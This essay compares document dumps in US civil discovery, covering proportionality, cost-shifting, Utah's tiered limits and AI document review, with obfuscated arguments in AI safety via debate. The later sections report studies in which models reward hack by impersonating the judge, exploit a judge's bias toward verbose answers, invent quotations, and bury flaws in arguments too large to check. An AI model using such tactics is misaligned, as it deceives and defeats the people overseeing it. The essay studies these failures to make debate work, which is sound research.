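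| Always weigh need against burden in a discovery dispute | 38% | 42% |
| Have narrowed the scope of discovery | 76% | 88% |
| Have ordered discovery in stages | 69% | 79% |
| Have shifted costs to the requesting party | 62% | 69% |
| Have ordered sampling | 33% | 63% |

Most of the judges knew about proportionality, and many had used the main tools at least once. But most waited for a dispute before acting, when the parties may already have spent a great deal. Since joining the bench, 45% of the district judges had received no training on managing discovery. Among the magistrate judges, 75% had received no training on proportionality from the Federal Judicial Center, which is responsible for educating federal judges.

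Grimm concluded that proportionality had failed mostly because judges saw their job as resolving disputes instead of managing cases, and because they lacked training. The survey makes this plausible but doesn't test it, because it did not compare the costs of cases before active and passive judges. It also covered fewer than a tenth of federal trial judges, who answered voluntarily at the end of a session about discovery. Grimm says that a few hours of a judge's attention can save the parties hundreds of hours, but the judge has to make time for this while handling hundreds of other cases.

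Closer management lets a judge stop plainly excessive requests, which the judge can recognize without a fine judgment about value. It also lets the judge correct an early mistake, for instance by reopening a search when the first stage turns up something unexpected. It can't remove Moss's difficulty, though, since even an attentive judge hasn't read the documents.

### Making the requesting party pay

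If courts can't judge the value of a request, they could make the requesting party pay for it and let that party decide whether it is worthwhile. A plaintiff that pays $20,000 for a search presumably thinks the search is worth at least that much. Payment is more informative than an argument that the case is strong, because a party with a weak claim would be reluctant to spend the money.

Under the presumption from *Oppenheimer*, the responding party pays unless a court orders otherwise. The leading decision on when to do so is a 2003 ruling in *Zubulake*. The court would consider shifting costs only for data that is relatively hard to reach, such as backup tapes. It then looked at seven factors:

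- how closely the request targets relevant information
- whether the information is available elsewhere
- the cost compared with the amount in dispute
- the cost compared with each side's resources
- which side is better able to control the cost
- the importance of the issues
- what each side would gain from the information.

In close cases the responding party would still pay. The ruling came from a trial court, so other courts do not have to follow it, and some have not.

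After the sample from the five tapes, the *Zubulake* court made the plaintiff pay 25% of a bill of more than $165,000, or at least $41,000. The plaintiff valued the case at $15 million to $19 million, and UBS valued it at about $1.2 million. Moss thinks the result shows how little help an ordinary plaintiff can expect, since this one had to pay a quarter of the cost despite having an unusually valuable claim and a narrow request for emails to or from five people.

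Other courts have shifted more of the cost. In *Wiginton v. CB Richard Ellis* (2004), employees suing over harassment had to pay 75% of a $249,000 search for pornographic and other harassing emails, or about $187,000. In *Boeynaems v. LA Fitness* (2012), a consumer fraud case that Grimm describes, the defendant had already produced a large amount of information at its own expense. The court told the plaintiffs to pay for any further discovery they thought was important. This order resembles Cooter and Rubinfeld's rule, which moves the cost to the requesting party after a certain point, though the court chose that point after discovery had begun.

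The 2015 amendment to Rule 26(c) expressly allows a court to allocate discovery expenses when it protects a party from undue burden. Courts already had this power, and the committee's notes say the change does not mean cost-shifting should become common.

Redish and McNamara (2011), in *Back to the Future*, argue that the presumption that the responding party pays for discovery is itself wrong. A party decides how much to spend on its own lawyers and benefits from their work, but when it answers a discovery request, its opponent determines the cost and gets the benefit. They call the present system a hidden subsidy, in which each party has to fund part of the other side's case.

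Their legal argument relies on *quantum meruit*, an old principle that someone who provides a benefit at another person's request can recover its value even without a contract. They admit the comparison is imperfect, since a responding party faces sanctions if it refuses, but they think this compulsion makes the lack of payment more unfair. They don't expect courts to abandon the presumption but hope courts will shift costs more often.

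The analogy leaves out why the responding party has the information. If the brake maker knowingly sold faulty brakes, its files contain evidence of its own conduct, and making the bus company pay to see them looks more like charging the victim for the investigation than ending a subsidy. Redish and McNamara's complaint is much stronger if the brake maker did nothing wrong, but the court doesn't yet know which is true.

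The main practical objection to making plaintiffs pay for production is that poorer ones could not afford to sue. Moss warns that this would endanger lawsuits that expose serious violations of the law. Few individual employees could have paid the $187,000 in *Wiginton*. Willingness to pay is also a poor guide to a search's value when money is short, because a plaintiff with an excellent case may decline a useful search they can't afford.

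Poorer litigants can suffer under the existing rule too. In 1936 Edward Finch, a New York judge whom Redish and McNamara quote, warned that without some way to recover discovery costs, a wealthy defendant could prolong a case until a poor plaintiff accepted an unfair settlement. Making the requesting party pay protects the plaintiff when the defendant sends excessive requests. A court can also split the cost and cap one side's share. In a 2014 Pennsylvania case, the two sides shared the cost of restoring and searching the plaintiff's emails, with the plaintiff paying at most $1,500.

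Cost-shifting is a remedy for excessive requests but could make a document dump worse. The bus company would have to pay for producing the brake maker's million documents and then pay its own lawyers to read them. A court could refuse to charge the bus company for useless documents, but someone would first have to identify them.

### What happened in Utah, and what England tried

There is little evidence on whether the 2015 amendment reduced costs, and the Bolch Judicial Institute's survey of cases that ended in late 2018 received too few responses to show whether it did.

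Utah provides a better test of stricter rules. In November 2011 its courts made proportionality the governing principle and put the burden of proving it on the party that wants the discovery. The parties must also disclose, without being asked, the documents and witnesses they may use at trial. The amount at stake places each case in one of three tiers, each with fixed limits on discovery.

| | $50,000 or less | Between $50,000 and $300,000 | $300,000 or more |
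|---|---|---|---|
| Written questions | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Document requests | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Requests to admit facts | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Hours of depositions of fact witnesses | 3 | 15 | 30 |
| Days to finish discovery of facts | 120 | 180 | 210 |

The National Center for State Courts, a research organization, compared cases filed before and after the change, surveyed lawyers, and held discussions with judges. Settlement rates rose by 13 to 18 percentage points, excluding debt collection and family cases. Cases of every type and tier ended sooner. Discovery disputes became less common in the top tier and in small cases other than debt collection, and those that did occur came about four months earlier. In debt collection cases, however, the share with a dispute doubled from 2.6% to 5.2%.

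The parties rarely asked for more discovery than the limits allowed. They filed agreements to exceed the limits in 0.9% of cases and filed contested motions to do so in 0.4%. Either the limits gave most parties enough discovery, or the parties were privately agreeing to exceed them, as several judges suspected. The deadlines worked less well, with lawyers reporting that they had finished fact discovery on time in 38% of cases in the lowest tier, 25% in the middle tier and none in the highest.

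Some plaintiffs seem to have claimed more money to get more discovery. After the change, a smaller share of cases fell into the lowest tier, yet a larger share of judgments were for less than $50,000. A limit that depends on the stakes gives a party a reason to exaggerate them, which is another form of Moss's problem of unreliable claims.

The rise in settlements is also hard to attribute to the discovery rules. Settlements rose even in cases where the defendant never answered the complaint and nobody expected any discovery. The National Center for State Courts suggests that the new rules affected those cases indirectly, but something else in Utah may have been encouraging settlement at the same time. The study had no comparison state, so it could not rule that out. It also found that cases sped up by similar amounts in courts with and without strong case management, which is some evidence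 against expecting much from closer management.

Utah limits how many document requests a party may make, but not how many documents the other side may produce in response. The federal proportionality rule similarly limits what a party may demand but does little to stop the other side from sending more. Rule 26(g) offers some protection, because it gives lawyers a general duty not to impose needless expense.

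In England, Practice Direction 57AD, which has governed disclosure in the country's main business courts since 2022, requires each party to make reasonable efforts to avoid handing over documents that are irrelevant to the issues chosen for disclosure. A party must also disclose documents it knows to be harmful to its own case, whether or not the other side asks for them. The brake maker would therefore have to hand over the damaging email if its managers knew about it. A party acting honestly could still produce an overwhelming number of documents under these rules. A company that had forgotten the email would not be hiding a document it knew about, and a large production might satisfy the duty of reasonable efforts if most of it were relevant.

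## Has machine review ended the advantage of burying documents?

A document dump works because reading is slow and expensive, so software that reads cheaply helps a good deal against crude padding. But the responding party usually runs the software that decides which documents go into the production.

### How the software works

In technology-assisted review, the brake maker's lawyers first read a sample of its emails, perhaps 2,000, and mark each one as relevant or not. A program called a classifier learns from these examples which features, such as particular words, distinguish the relevant emails. It then scores the unread emails and ranks them from most to least likely to be relevant.

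The lawyers read down the ranking. In a version called continuous active learning, the classifier keeps retraining on their decisions, so the ranking improves as they go. Relevant emails become rarer further down, and the lawyers stop when finding another one would cost more than it seems to be worth. They neither read nor produce the emails below that point.

Someone reads a random sample of the whole collection to estimate what the review missed. The main measure is recall, the share of relevant documents that the review found. A second measure, precision, is the share of selected documents that are relevant.

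Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalyzed a test in which the law firm Redgrave reviewed 45,004 documents from opioid litigation in two ways. In the first, contract lawyers read the documents that a classifier ranked highly and decided which were relevant. In the second, aiR, a language model sold by Relativity, judged relevance from written instructions. An expert then read a random sample of 1,000 documents and judged 73 of them relevant. The published percentages imply the following counts in that sample.

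| | Relevant documents found, of 73 | Documents selected, of 1,000 | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier and contract lawyers | 47 | 120 | 64.4% | 39.2% |
| Language model | 64 | 224 | 87.7% | 28.6% |

If 7.3% of the documents in the whole collection were relevant, there were about 3,300 relevant documents, and the first review missed roughly 1,200 of them. These estimates are loose because the sample contained only 73 relevant documents. The first review's true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 75%.

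### How well it reads, and at what price

Courts accepted classifiers years ago. In *Da Silva Moore* (2012), a federal court in New York approved a plan for the parties to cooperate in choosing the training documents and checking the results. In *Hyles v. New York City* (2016), the same court called this kind of review "the best and most efficient search tool" but would not force the city to use it. *Legal Tech, Civil Procedure, and the Future of Adversarialism* (Engstrom and Gelbach, 2020) cites expert testimony from a 2014 tax case that a classifier would cut the cost of discovery from $500,000 to $80,000.

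Cormack and Grossman argue that Redgrave's figures, which seem to show that language models have made classifiers obsolete, come from an unfair comparison. Contract lawyers had the final say only in the classifier's review, and they rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered relevant. The classifier had the higher recall when both reviews were decided in the same way. Its recall was 97.2% against the language model's 88% when the software had the final say, and 64% against 59.5% when the contract lawyers did. So nearly all of the documents missed in the classifier's review were ones that it had found and a person had then rejected. The 97.2% is less impressive than it looks, because the classifier had passed 34,409 of the 45,004 documents on to the lawyers.

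A cheaper classifier, trained on the contract lawyers' decisions about just 2,000 documents, did about as well as the language model. Preparing the text takes less than an hour, and the classifier then takes eight seconds to train and run on ordinary hardware. Cormack and Grossman developed the method, so they have an interest in its success. They point out that the test covered a single, heavily publicized dispute, so the results may be a poor guide to cases that are new to everyone.

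Newer language models aren't automatically better at this. *TiAb Review Plugin* (2026) tested several on a similar task, picking out relevant medical studies. The two latest models in Google's Gemini Flash line had the highest precision of that line and the lowest recall (91.1% and 88.9%). Lowering the score needed for selection raised the latest model's recall to 97.5%, but its precision fell to 38.9%. A party looking for one damaging email would normally accept that trade-off, while a party paying people to check every selected document might not.

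It is hard to say who can afford these tools. Relativity's subscription includes some AI use and charges extra beyond that, but the company declined to tell Cormack and Grossman how large the allowance or the charges were. Cormack and Grossman's own classifier derives from open-source code, so a small firm could run something similar if it had someone who knew how. Engstrom and Gelbach expect software, technologists and expert witnesses to add costs, which in a small case could exceed the savings on lawyers' time.

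### Who controls the settings

*Vulnerabilities in Discovery Tech* (Guha, Henderson and Zambrano, 2022) examines how a party could abuse review software it controls. The brake maker could leave the test engineers' emails out of the training sample, so the classifier never learns the words engineers use for the fault. It could define relevance narrowly, so an email about "pedal feel" doesn't count as an email about brake failure. Or it could stop reading early and call the remaining documents too expensive to review. Guha and colleagues think the right review processes can prevent such abuse, and call for better measures of how well the software performs.

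The usual measures can make a review look thorough even when it misses many relevant documents. One of them is the elusion rate, the share of rejected documents that are actually relevant. In Redgrave's test, the classifier and contract lawyers rejected 880 of the 1,000 sampled documents, and 26 of those 880 were relevant, an elusion rate of just under 3%. The review missed more than a third of the relevant documents, but the rate was low mainly because relevant documents were rare to begin with.

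Recall has a different weakness because it counts every relevant document equally. If the brake maker has 1,000 relevant emails and produces 900, its recall is 90%, even if the missing 100 are the worst ones. A random check is unlikely to expose the omission, because a sample of 1,000 documents from a collection of a million has a one in a thousand chance of including any particular email.

Neither measure discourages a dump. A party that hands over every document it owns has perfect recall and an elusion rate of zero. Only precision would reveal the padding, and a party with low precision can say it was being thorough. In Redgrave's test, more than 70% of the documents the language model selected were irrelevant by the expert's judgments, though no one had acted in bad faith.

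Whether the requesting party sees any of these numbers depends largely on what it negotiated. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, a proposed antitrust class action in California, LinkedIn ran 25 searches to narrow its files and then used aiR to identify the relevant documents among those that remained. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Federal Magistrate Judge Treats LinkedIn’s Relativity aiR Workflow as TAR*, the plaintiffs asked the court to forbid the initial searches, to make LinkedIn run aiR on the complete files of all 19 employees concerned, and to make LinkedIn disclose its error rates. In July 2026 the court refused all three. Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) explains that the plaintiffs first had to point to a specific deficiency in the production.

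That is a hard test for a party that doesn't know what is missing. The plaintiffs had to identify a deficiency before they could get the error rates, which might have helped them find one. The court had a reason for its rule, since every production would otherwise lead to a second round of discovery about how the first was done. DLA Piper's *Court greenlights generative AI for document review* (2026) describes the ruling as the first by a federal court to accept a language model's final decisions on relevance. The plaintiffs had not challenged this use of the model, however, so the court never had to weigh arguments against it.

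A week later, another court in the same district entered an order in *James v. Cerebras* that gives the requesting party much more. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) lists some of the order's terms, including a log of each revision to the language model's instructions, sampling of the rejected documents at 95% confidence, and a maximum elusion rate of 3%. The parties had agreed to these terms themselves. Going by the point estimate alone, Redgrave's first review would have just met the 3% limit.

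Courts sometimes order a check even when the parties haven't agreed to one. In June 2025, in litigation over sexual assaults on Uber passengers, a court let Uber examine samples of the plaintiffs' social media activity and see which items the plaintiffs' lawyers had marked as relevant, according to JD Supra's *2026 eDiscovery Guidance from 2025 Cases*. Some scholars would go further and have the requesting party train the software, but Engstrom and Gelbach note that the responding party would still have to read the training documents first to remove privileged ones.

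### When writing is cheap too

The same technology also makes it cheaper to file and fight lawsuits. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) found that the share of federal civil cases with at least one side lacking a lawyer, excluding cases brought by prisoners, stayed near 11% for about two decades, then reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. By the second quarter of 2025, the number of docket entries (filings, orders and scheduled hearings) that these cases generated in their first 180 days had risen 158% per court. Part of that rise came from more cases and part from more entries per case, which rose 38%, compared with 23% in cases where both sides had lawyers.

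Shah and Levy also ran AI-text detection software on 200 complaints from each year. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022 and 18% of those from early 2026. The share may be higher in state courts. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that a Stanford study found signs of AI writing in over a third of this year's civil suits, excluding debt collection cases, in two California counties.

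The timing suggests that AI is contributing to the rise, but Shah and Levy don't claim to have shown this, because everyone got access to the tools at once, leaving no comparison group. More filings may also be good news. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* suggests the same data may show AI helping people reach court without a lawyer. How well they do there is less clear. Shah and Levy found that outcomes had hardly changed, but *The New Pro Se*, which studied civil rights and some other federal cases, found that courts were more likely to dismiss the complaints it flagged as AI-written.

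None of this research counts discovery requests, and the growth it found has little bearing on document dumps because it is concentrated in simple disputes such as consumer credit and foreclosure. In complex categories such as patents and product liability, where large productions are common, entries per case hardly rose for people without lawyers. Requests also already cost little to write, so a language model can't save the requesting party much.

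Volume is more likely to grow because courts allow broader requests when answering them costs less. Engstrom and Gelbach raise this possibility and cite a 2013 case in which the court rejected a complaint about burden partly because software could do the review at "a fraction of the cost". If software cuts the cost per document by 80% and courts then allow requests covering five times as many documents, the total bill stays the same. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI Won’t Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, think something like this happened when documents became digital, though they acknowledge that the evidence is too thin to establish cause. In their account, searching got easier, but lawyers used the growing number of files to raise each other's costs.

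Companies may also have more documents to hand over. In 2020 Engstrom and Gelbach doubted that the supply would grow without limit, because people can only write and read so much email. They cited a forecast that business email per person would rise from 122 messages a day in 2015 to only 126 in 2019. That limit is weaker now that language models can draft messages and summarize every meeting.

### What happens to the dump

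Engstrom and Gelbach predicted that review software would narrow the gap in costs between the parties, because the responding party has the most to review and so the most to save. Their main caveat was that the requesting party might save just as much, leaving the gap unchanged. They were thinking of defendants under pressure to settle. In a document dump, the requesting party is the victim, so its savings matter most. Engstrom and Gelbach also worried that better tools would widen the information gap between richer and poorer litigants. This could happen in a dump, since a party without the software still has to read the documents by hand.

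Suppose the bus company has the software. It has received a million documents and can pay people to read 100,000 of them. In Redgrave's test, the language model wrongly selected about 17% of the irrelevant documents. At that rate, it would select around 170,000 of the bus company's million, and with 88% recall the damaging email would probably be among them. The company's lawyers could read a little over half of that selection, so their chance of finding the email would be about 50%, compared with 10% if they chose documents at random. They could improve their chance further by starting with the documents that scored highest.

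But if the brake maker doubles the pile to two million, the chance falls to about 25%. Padding still works, because people have to check what the software selects, and a bigger pile produces more false alarms. It works better when the padding resembles the relevant documents. The irrelevant documents in Redgrave's test came from the same drug company's files as the relevant ones, so they were easy to confuse. Software would reject nearly all of the camera manuals in *Felman*. To bury an email now, a brake maker needs thousands of documents that resemble it, and it may well have them in its files, such as routine test reports on brakes that passed.

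When software makes documents cheap to review, leaving the email out also becomes more attractive than burying it. A party that knowingly withholds a relevant document breaks the rules, but one whose reasonable search misses it generally does not. LinkedIn's 25 searches removed documents before any software judged their relevance. If the brake maker's engineers called the fault "the Tuesday problem" and none of its searches included that phrase, the bus company would never receive the email, so its software could not find it.

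## What corresponds to a document dump in an AI debate?

An AI debater has no files to hand over, but it can make its argument so large that it exhausts the judge's attention or its opponent's computation. The argument can be any size, whereas a brake maker can bury an email only among documents it already has.

Long statements exhaust the judge, and so do long lists of separate points. This is the easier problem to solve, because a court can refuse to search an oversized filing, as in *Heinrich*, and the rules of a debate can cap the length of each statement, as the original proposal, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), suggested.

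A cap does much less to protect the opponent. Suppose every claim rests on two subclaims, and the opponent picks one of them to challenge at each step. After 20 steps the judge has read only 40 subclaims, but the complete argument has 2²⁰ (just over a million) at its lowest level, most of which nobody has to write out. If exactly one of these is false, the opponent must choose the right branch at every step to reach it. An opponent guessing at random has about a one in a million chance of doing so.

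### The experiments with human debaters

Barnes and colleagues at OpenAI, who tested debate on physics questions, tried several sets of rules before they ran into this problem. At first they let debaters write free-form statements of up to 350 characters and showed the transcripts to crowd workers, who tended to rush. They then switched to better judges who could question the debaters, but the debates still didn't work reliably, even when very smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

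The next rules divided a debate into rounds. In each round, both debaters supported their positions with two to four claims in at most 250 characters, then raised objections to each other's claims. A debater could concede an objection or contest it. One contested objection became the subject of the next round, and the judge decided the whole debate on the final round, which was supposed to be very narrow. To be cautious, the team let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue.

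The character limit kept the judge's reading short, but it is hard to define an unfamiliar concept in 250 characters. A dishonest debater could say something vague and later claim to have meant whatever was convenient. The team countered this with a form of cross-examination. To find judges who were attentive but still needed the debaters' help, the team accepted only people who answered five reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong.

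One problem remained after all of these changes. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that dishonest debaters could often make obfuscated arguments, where both debaters might know that the conclusion was wrong but neither knew which step was flawed. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater could construct such an argument for every physics question they had been studying, and a judge could not distinguish it from an honest one.

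### An argument with a flaw nobody can find

The simplest example is about RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. Its makers produced it by multiplying two large primes, which they never published. The debaters disagree about whether the number has any factors besides 1 and itself. The honest debater says it does, and supports this with a primality test, a quick procedure that can show a number isn't prime without finding its factors. The debater also supplies a proof that the test works.

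The dishonest debater says the number is prime and offers two claims:

1. It has no prime factor below X.
2. It has no prime factor between X and its square root.

Together these claims would prove the number prime, because any number that isn't prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root. (Barnes and Christiano's version also covers factors above the square root. But the larger of the two primes is always there, so the opponent would know which claim to attack first.) The dishonest debater chooses X so that the smaller prime is equally likely to be above or below it.

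The honest debater knows that one of the two claims is false but can't tell which. Whichever claim it challenges, the dishonest debater splits that claim's range in two and makes the same pair of claims about the halves. If the honest debater could always tell which claim was false, it could keep halving the range until it found the prime. That would factor RSA-2048, which is far harder than running the test.

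The same trick works in formal logic for any false claim F. The dishonest debater picks a statement A that seems as likely to be true as false, and argues that A is true and that A implies F. If A is false, the first claim is wrong. If A is true, the second is wrong, because a true statement can't imply a false one. To defend A, the debater picks another uncertain statement B and argues that B implies A, and that if B implies A, then A is true. It can split "A implies F" in the same way. Exactly one of the resulting four claims is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. Each further round of splitting doubles the number of claims, so the debater can make the chance that any particular claim is false as small as it wants.

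Barnes and Christiano give a similar recipe for arguments about physics, which are less tidy. The dishonest debater chooses a subclaim that an honest debater might plausibly make and that is substantial enough to help support the answer. The subclaim should probably be true if the debater's answer is right, and have about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then defends that subclaim with further subclaims chosen the same way. After enough repetitions, either the answer is right or the debater has slipped in many useful false claims.

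Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA-2048 argument would fool a judge in practice. The honest debater could explain that finding a factor is much harder than finding a mistake in the proof of a primality test, so a failed search for a factor is much weaker evidence that none exists than a failed search for a mistake. They worry more about the physics arguments, where the honest side's case can also be long and fragile. They diagrammed parts of two honest arguments, and each had about 30 subclaims before they were halfway through. At the lowest level, the largest disagreement was over whether a subclaim was almost certain or 96% likely.

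A judge can hardly settle a disagreement that small, but such disagreements add up. If 30 independent subclaims each have a 96% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only 29%. Barnes and Christiano found that the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single subclaim to side with the honest debater, which they considered probably unreasonable.

### "There is a flaw, but I can't find it"

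The honest debater can tell the judge that the argument must be wrong somewhere. This may well be true, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument, with one debater saying that an error is too unlikely to worry about and the other saying that there is probably one somewhere. Any step the judge checks will be correct if the argument is sound, and almost always correct if it is flawed.

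Checking a sample barely helps the judge tell these situations apart. Suppose an argument has a million subclaims, and the judge thinks it equally likely that all are true or that exactly one is false. The judge checks 10,000 at random and finds nothing wrong. The probability that the argument is sound rises only from 50% to 50.3%.

If the judge sides with whoever says there is a flaw, the honest debater can't win with any long argument, but if the judge demands to see the flaw, the dishonest debater wins with an obfuscated one. The court in *Schulte* faced a similar choice and required the plaintiffs to point to a specific deficiency in LinkedIn's production.

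The honest debater could escape this if it could convince the judge that a real flaw would have been easy to find. Readers of *Debate update* suggested that the honest debater start a separate debate about whether the opponent's argument looks obfuscated. One author agreed that this was the obvious next step, but doubted it would be enough. A physicist who has solved many problems may distrust an argument because its approach feels messy, but a layperson cannot check that feeling.

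Another reader proposed that both debaters write out their full arguments before the debate, so that each could quote the other's unsupported statements. The author agreed that this would work, but only for arguments short enough to write down.

Random checks do work if the conclusion can survive a few errors. Suppose the conclusion can be wrong only if at least 1% of the subclaims are false. If it is wrong, a judge who checks 300 subclaims at random has at least a 95% chance of catching a false one. Such an argument is called stable, and some newer protocols rely on stability. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments that are either this stable or small enough to check.

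A reader asked whether the team had shown the flawed arguments to other experts to see if they could find the errors, and one of the authors replied, "Not systematically." So we know that the team's own debaters got stuck, but not how often an outside physicist would. The author added that people may not be naturally good at this strategy and that AI models might be better at it.

### Why this breaks the 2018 guarantee

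The 2018 result that debate lets a judge settle any problem in PSPACE assumes perfect play, which includes always knowing which subclaim to challenge. A debater facing an obfuscated argument can't tell which one to challenge.

The researchers had hoped that a capable model, even with limited computation, would understand a problem in some compact way, as when a physicist sees immediately how a melting iceberg will affect the water level. The model could then explain only the disputed part of its reasoning to the judge. Barnes and Christiano came to think this was too optimistic. An expert is often justified in being 90% confident of an answer without being able to write out, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check step by step. The expert's understanding also doesn't help much with a flawed argument whose structure is unrelated to how they think about the problem.

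Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters can do only quick computations, the judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA. For these problems, one system provides a complete proof, and the judge checks it quickly using some random choices. MA is therefore much like NP, and many computer scientists suspect the two are equal. A judge can settle NP problems with a single AI system, so adding an opponent gains almost nothing in the worst case. Barnes and Christiano note that anyone with enough computation to check every step could skip the debate, have both sides write out their proofs in full, and run a checker over them.

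### What happens with real models

We can't learn much from early experiments about burying an opponent in material, because most of them gave both debaters the whole text and hid it from the judge. Neither debater had to search through a pile that the other had made. Michael and colleagues (2023) used human debaters and, according to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, hired half of New York University's debate team. Their judges did significantly better after a debate than after hearing from a consultant, a single adviser who argues for one answer.

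Khan and colleagues (2024) found gains with language models as debaters, but the gains were smaller when the judge could also see the text. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) tried mathematics, coding and logic problems without a hidden text and found smaller gains. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was the first study in which training models to debate made judges more accurate.

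More recent studies use much stronger models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) describes five experiments in which a total of 507 people judged statements about little-known developments in science and technology. In the main debate experiment, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, and the share of people who chose the true one rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When a single model argued for one answer, the share went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

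The study deliberately included about as many people with a false belief about the general topic as with a true one, which helps explain the debate group's low initial accuracy. Guessing at random would have given them 50%, and the debates left them only a little above that. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Results with weaker AI models as judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A weak judge can therefore do worse with a debate than without one, even when both sides have the same ability and the same number of words.

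In May, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal had asked whether debate helps a weaker model decide which of a stronger model's answers deserve a reward (*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, 2026). They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. One copy of the stronger model proposed an answer, another acted as a critic that could agree or disagree, and the weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The researchers scored the judge on how well it recognized both right and wrong answers, and compared debate with a setup in which a consultant defended the answer alone.

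Debate raised the score by 14 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of debater and judge and made no measurable difference in the other two. One of the three gains fell to 7 points under a simpler prompt. Debate's extra computation does not fully explain the gains, at least on the programming problems, because adding a second consultant did not close the gap.

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge checked what the critic said. In one of the two unsuccessful pairings, the judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one, because it mostly summarized the critic's view. So even a short critique can displace a judge's own work. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky and colleagues, June 2026), an update that added mathematics problems, describes the condition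 for success as a minimum level of ability in the judge.

### Do judges favor longer arguments?

The clearest sign that they do comes from an August study, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. The judge never saw the correct answers and stayed fixed during training. The researchers wanted to reduce reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of solving the problem.

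With no critic, the solver quickly learned to write comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's own responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

In the debate version, a critic argued that the solution was wrong and received the share of the reward that the solver did not. The same model learned both roles. In preliminary runs, the critiques had no limit and grew much longer, and the critic soon won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was correct. Kenton and colleagues attribute this to the judge's bias toward verbose answers. They think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge in some such way unless the rules restrict them.

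Limiting the critic to 50, 100 or 150 words fixed the problem. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers trained the solver on the correct answers. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak as training went on. But a short limit can stop a critic from explaining a subtle error, which Kenton and colleagues consider a real drawback. At 150 words the critic was already more aggressive, used bold text and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated.

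This is good evidence that an unrestricted critic can overwhelm a model judge, but weaker evidence that length alone was responsible, since the critiques may also have become more forceful or more misleading as they got longer. To isolate length, someone would have to show judges short and long versions of the same criticism. Length is still a plausible explanation, because Zheng and colleagues found verbosity bias in model judges in 2023. Carro and colleagues gave both sides the same word limit, so their experiments don't show whether people share this bias.

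Extra turns can also help. Kenton and colleagues also tested a judge weakened by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. This judge did better when the solver could answer the critique. With that rebuttal, the solver became nearly as accurate as it did with the normal judge and no rebuttal. The normal judge gained nothing from the rebuttal in preliminary tests. A judge that can work out the answer has less need for rebuttals. Elasky and colleagues likewise found that rebuttals made no difference, though they measured only the judge's verdicts and did not train any models.

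In the weakened judge's debates, the critic mostly bluffed when the solver could not reply. It routinely invented quotations or falsely said that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. The rules limited the length of a critique but did not require its quotations to be checked. When the solver could reply, it used capital letters and accusations of its own, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics.

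### Could either side outspend the other?

The recent experiments mostly prevent either side from using more resources than the other by giving both roles to the same model and limiting what it can write.

| Study | Turns | Limits on length | Could one side use more computation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues | Three for each debater | 100 words a turn | Not by design |
| Elasky and colleagues | An answer, then two rounds of speeches | A fixed budget for each speech | Not by design |
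| Kenton and colleagues | A solution and a critique, sometimes a rebuttal | 50 to 150 words for critiques and rebuttals, none for solutions | Not by design |
| Arcadia Alignment | A solution and a critique, sometimes a rebuttal | One to three paragraphs for critiques and rebuttals | Yes, by choosing among more drafts |

None of these studies gives one debater more resources than the other for building or checking a single argument. In the closest experiment, by the research group Arcadia Alignment, each side could choose among several drafts. For each of 28 coding, logic and proof problems, a model wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, which cost about $500 per problem. The researchers could then calculate what would happen if, for example, the solver submitted the most convincing of 20 solutions while the critic had to use its first attempt.

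On the coding problems, a solver with many drafts and no critic won more often but was right less often, because it selected whichever drafts fooled the judge. Adding a critic with a single draft removed this effect, and letting the critic choose the best of ten drafts made almost no further difference. This is mildly reassuring, since the critic needed far fewer attempts than the solver. But the sample was small, and the extra drafts helped the solver find a convincing solution, not build an argument too large to check.

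The experiments also provide little evidence about obfuscated arguments. The debaters argued over one answer for a few turns and did not break it into a deep tree of subclaims, so they could not hide a flaw among a million steps. Elasky and colleagues say that the concern does not directly apply to their version of debate. In many of their problems, a critic could also demonstrate a flaw with a single example, such as an input that makes a program fail.

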